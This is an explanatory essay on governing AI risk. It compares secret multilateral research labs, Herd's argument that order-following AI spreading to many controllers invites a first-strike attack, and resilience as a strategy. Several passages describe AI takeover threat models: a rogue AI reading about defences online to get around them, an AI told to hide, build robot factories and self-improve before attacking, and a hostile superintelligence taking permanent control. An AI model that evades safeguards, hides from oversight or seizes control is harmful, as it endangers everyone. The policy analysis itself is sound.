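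Bengio doesn't want to leave this work to companies, because they would hide important discoveries from one another and might sacrifice safety for profit. For example, an AI that can't act on its own is safer but has fewer commercial uses. Governments might use the AI against other countries or their own political opponents. Even a democracy could become authoritarian, and if it had the world's most advanced AI, everyone would be in danger. So the plan depends on avoiding any single point of failure, as Bengio also stresses in *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*. If one member country turned authoritarian, the others would have AI of similar strength.

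The laboratories would share discoveries with one another but keep their defensive methods secret from everyone else. Otherwise a rogue AI could read about the methods on the internet and design attacks to get around them. The laboratories would also keep secret any discoveries that could make other people's AI more powerful.

However, secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders were able to break the cryptographic system SIKE on a laptop because its designers had published it. If a secret laboratory had designed something equally weak, its staff might have relied on it for years. The public would also struggle to check whether the laboratories were keeping to their purpose.

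Sharing information among more laboratories makes secrets harder to keep. If ten laboratories shared everything and each had an independent 2% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 18%. Sharing a training method could also spread a hidden fault to every laboratory's AI, so the network would still have a single point of failure.

A possible compromise is to keep the methods secret from the public but let inspectors from the other member countries examine them, much as Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside companies. The laboratories could still publish their accidents, their spending and the limits on what their AI may do. They could also prioritise defences that work even when everyone knows about them, such as air filters.

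### If aligned AI spreads to everyone

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd finds disaster frighteningly likely even if developers learn to align AI.

Herd expects the first very capable AIs to follow orders, because that seems easier than giving an AI good values of its own, and because the people in charge like power. If AI advances fairly gradually, the first group to have such an AI will find it hard to stop others from building more. The group would have to sabotage rival projects and watch for new ones, which could fail or lead to nuclear war.

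More and more people would then control AIs that could improve themselves. Eventually one of these people might order an AI to hide, build robot factories, become more intelligent and attack before anyone else does. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Everyone would be better off with peace, but each has a reason to strike first.

The danger grows with the number of people who control such AIs. If each had an independent 0.1% chance a year of ordering an attack, the chance of at least one attack would be about 0.9% a year with nine people and 63% with 1,000. Herd notes that humanity has survived its nuclear standoff so far, but with only nine countries involved.

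A reader of the essay objected that if the first attacker can defeat everyone else, a well-meaning group should also be able to stop everyone else. Herd replied that this might be possible but would still be very difficult and bloody. Decent people would hesitate to risk mass destruction, so the person who acts first is likely to be one of the worst.

Herd may overestimate how easily an attacker could hide. Robot factories need electricity, metal and computer chips, and somebody might notice them. If defenders had a 5% chance each month of finding a secret robot factory, they would have about an 84% chance of finding it within three years. They would have much less time if the attacker's AI could improve itself within weeks, or if it needed only a small laboratory to make a pathogen.

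After discussing the problem with readers, Herd hoped that the first groups to control such AI would declare a worldwide moratorium, use their AI to enforce it with as little force as possible, and share the benefits with other countries. This could prevent the race to attack first, but it carries the same danger as Bostrom's worldwide surveillance, because those groups could also crush all opposition. Buterin criticises plans like this for giving a few people extreme and secretive power and hoping they use it wisely.

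Countries could make that power less dangerous by sharing and limiting it. For example, a treaty might let inspectors from several countries shut down unauthorised AI projects in large data centres, but give them no power over anything else. The inspectors could still miss projects in smaller data centres, and countries would have to agree on the treaty before too many people had the dangerous AI.

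### Recovering from successful attacks

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to cope with harm, instead of trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They think such restrictions are hard to enforce because the knowledge needed to build AI spreads widely. They also think restrictions concentrate power and leave society poorly prepared if the restrictions fail. Narayanan and Kapoor would put many protections where attacks arrive, such as in email systems, which can catch fraudulent messages whichever AI wrote them.

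Resilience can be a good investment even when an attack is unlikely. Suppose a hospital has a 10% chance each year of an attack that makes its records unusable for 20 days, and each day costs it $1 million. Its expected loss is $2 million a year. Halving the chance of an attack would save $1 million a year. Keeping backups offline and practising until the hospital can restore the records in two days would save $1.8 million a year.

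Recovery also gives people a chance to learn. Buterin writes that one version of a civilisation's technology often causes a problem that the next version fixes. Air pollution has fallen a great deal since London's Great Smog of 1952, and the ozone layer is recovering because countries agreed to protect it. He stresses that neither improvement happened automatically.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, which would leave time for this kind of learning. If they are right, society could deal with many of the dangers through resilience. But if AI advances as quickly as Amodei fears, a much worse attack may come before people have learned from the last one.

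Preparation can help people survive some very large disasters. For example, stored food and local sources of electricity could save many people who would otherwise die when supply chains broke down after a nuclear war. But if a disease killed everyone, nobody would be left to use such backups. An AI that took permanent control could prevent people from rebuilding, and Buterin warns that a hostile superintelligence might reach even people on Mars.

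If a failure that nobody could recover from had a 0.5% chance of happening each year, it would have about a 22% chance of happening within 50 years. Faster recovery from lesser attacks would reduce that figure only if those attacks could grow into an irrecoverable one. To reduce it, people would have to prevent the irrecoverable attack or stop it the first time it happens.
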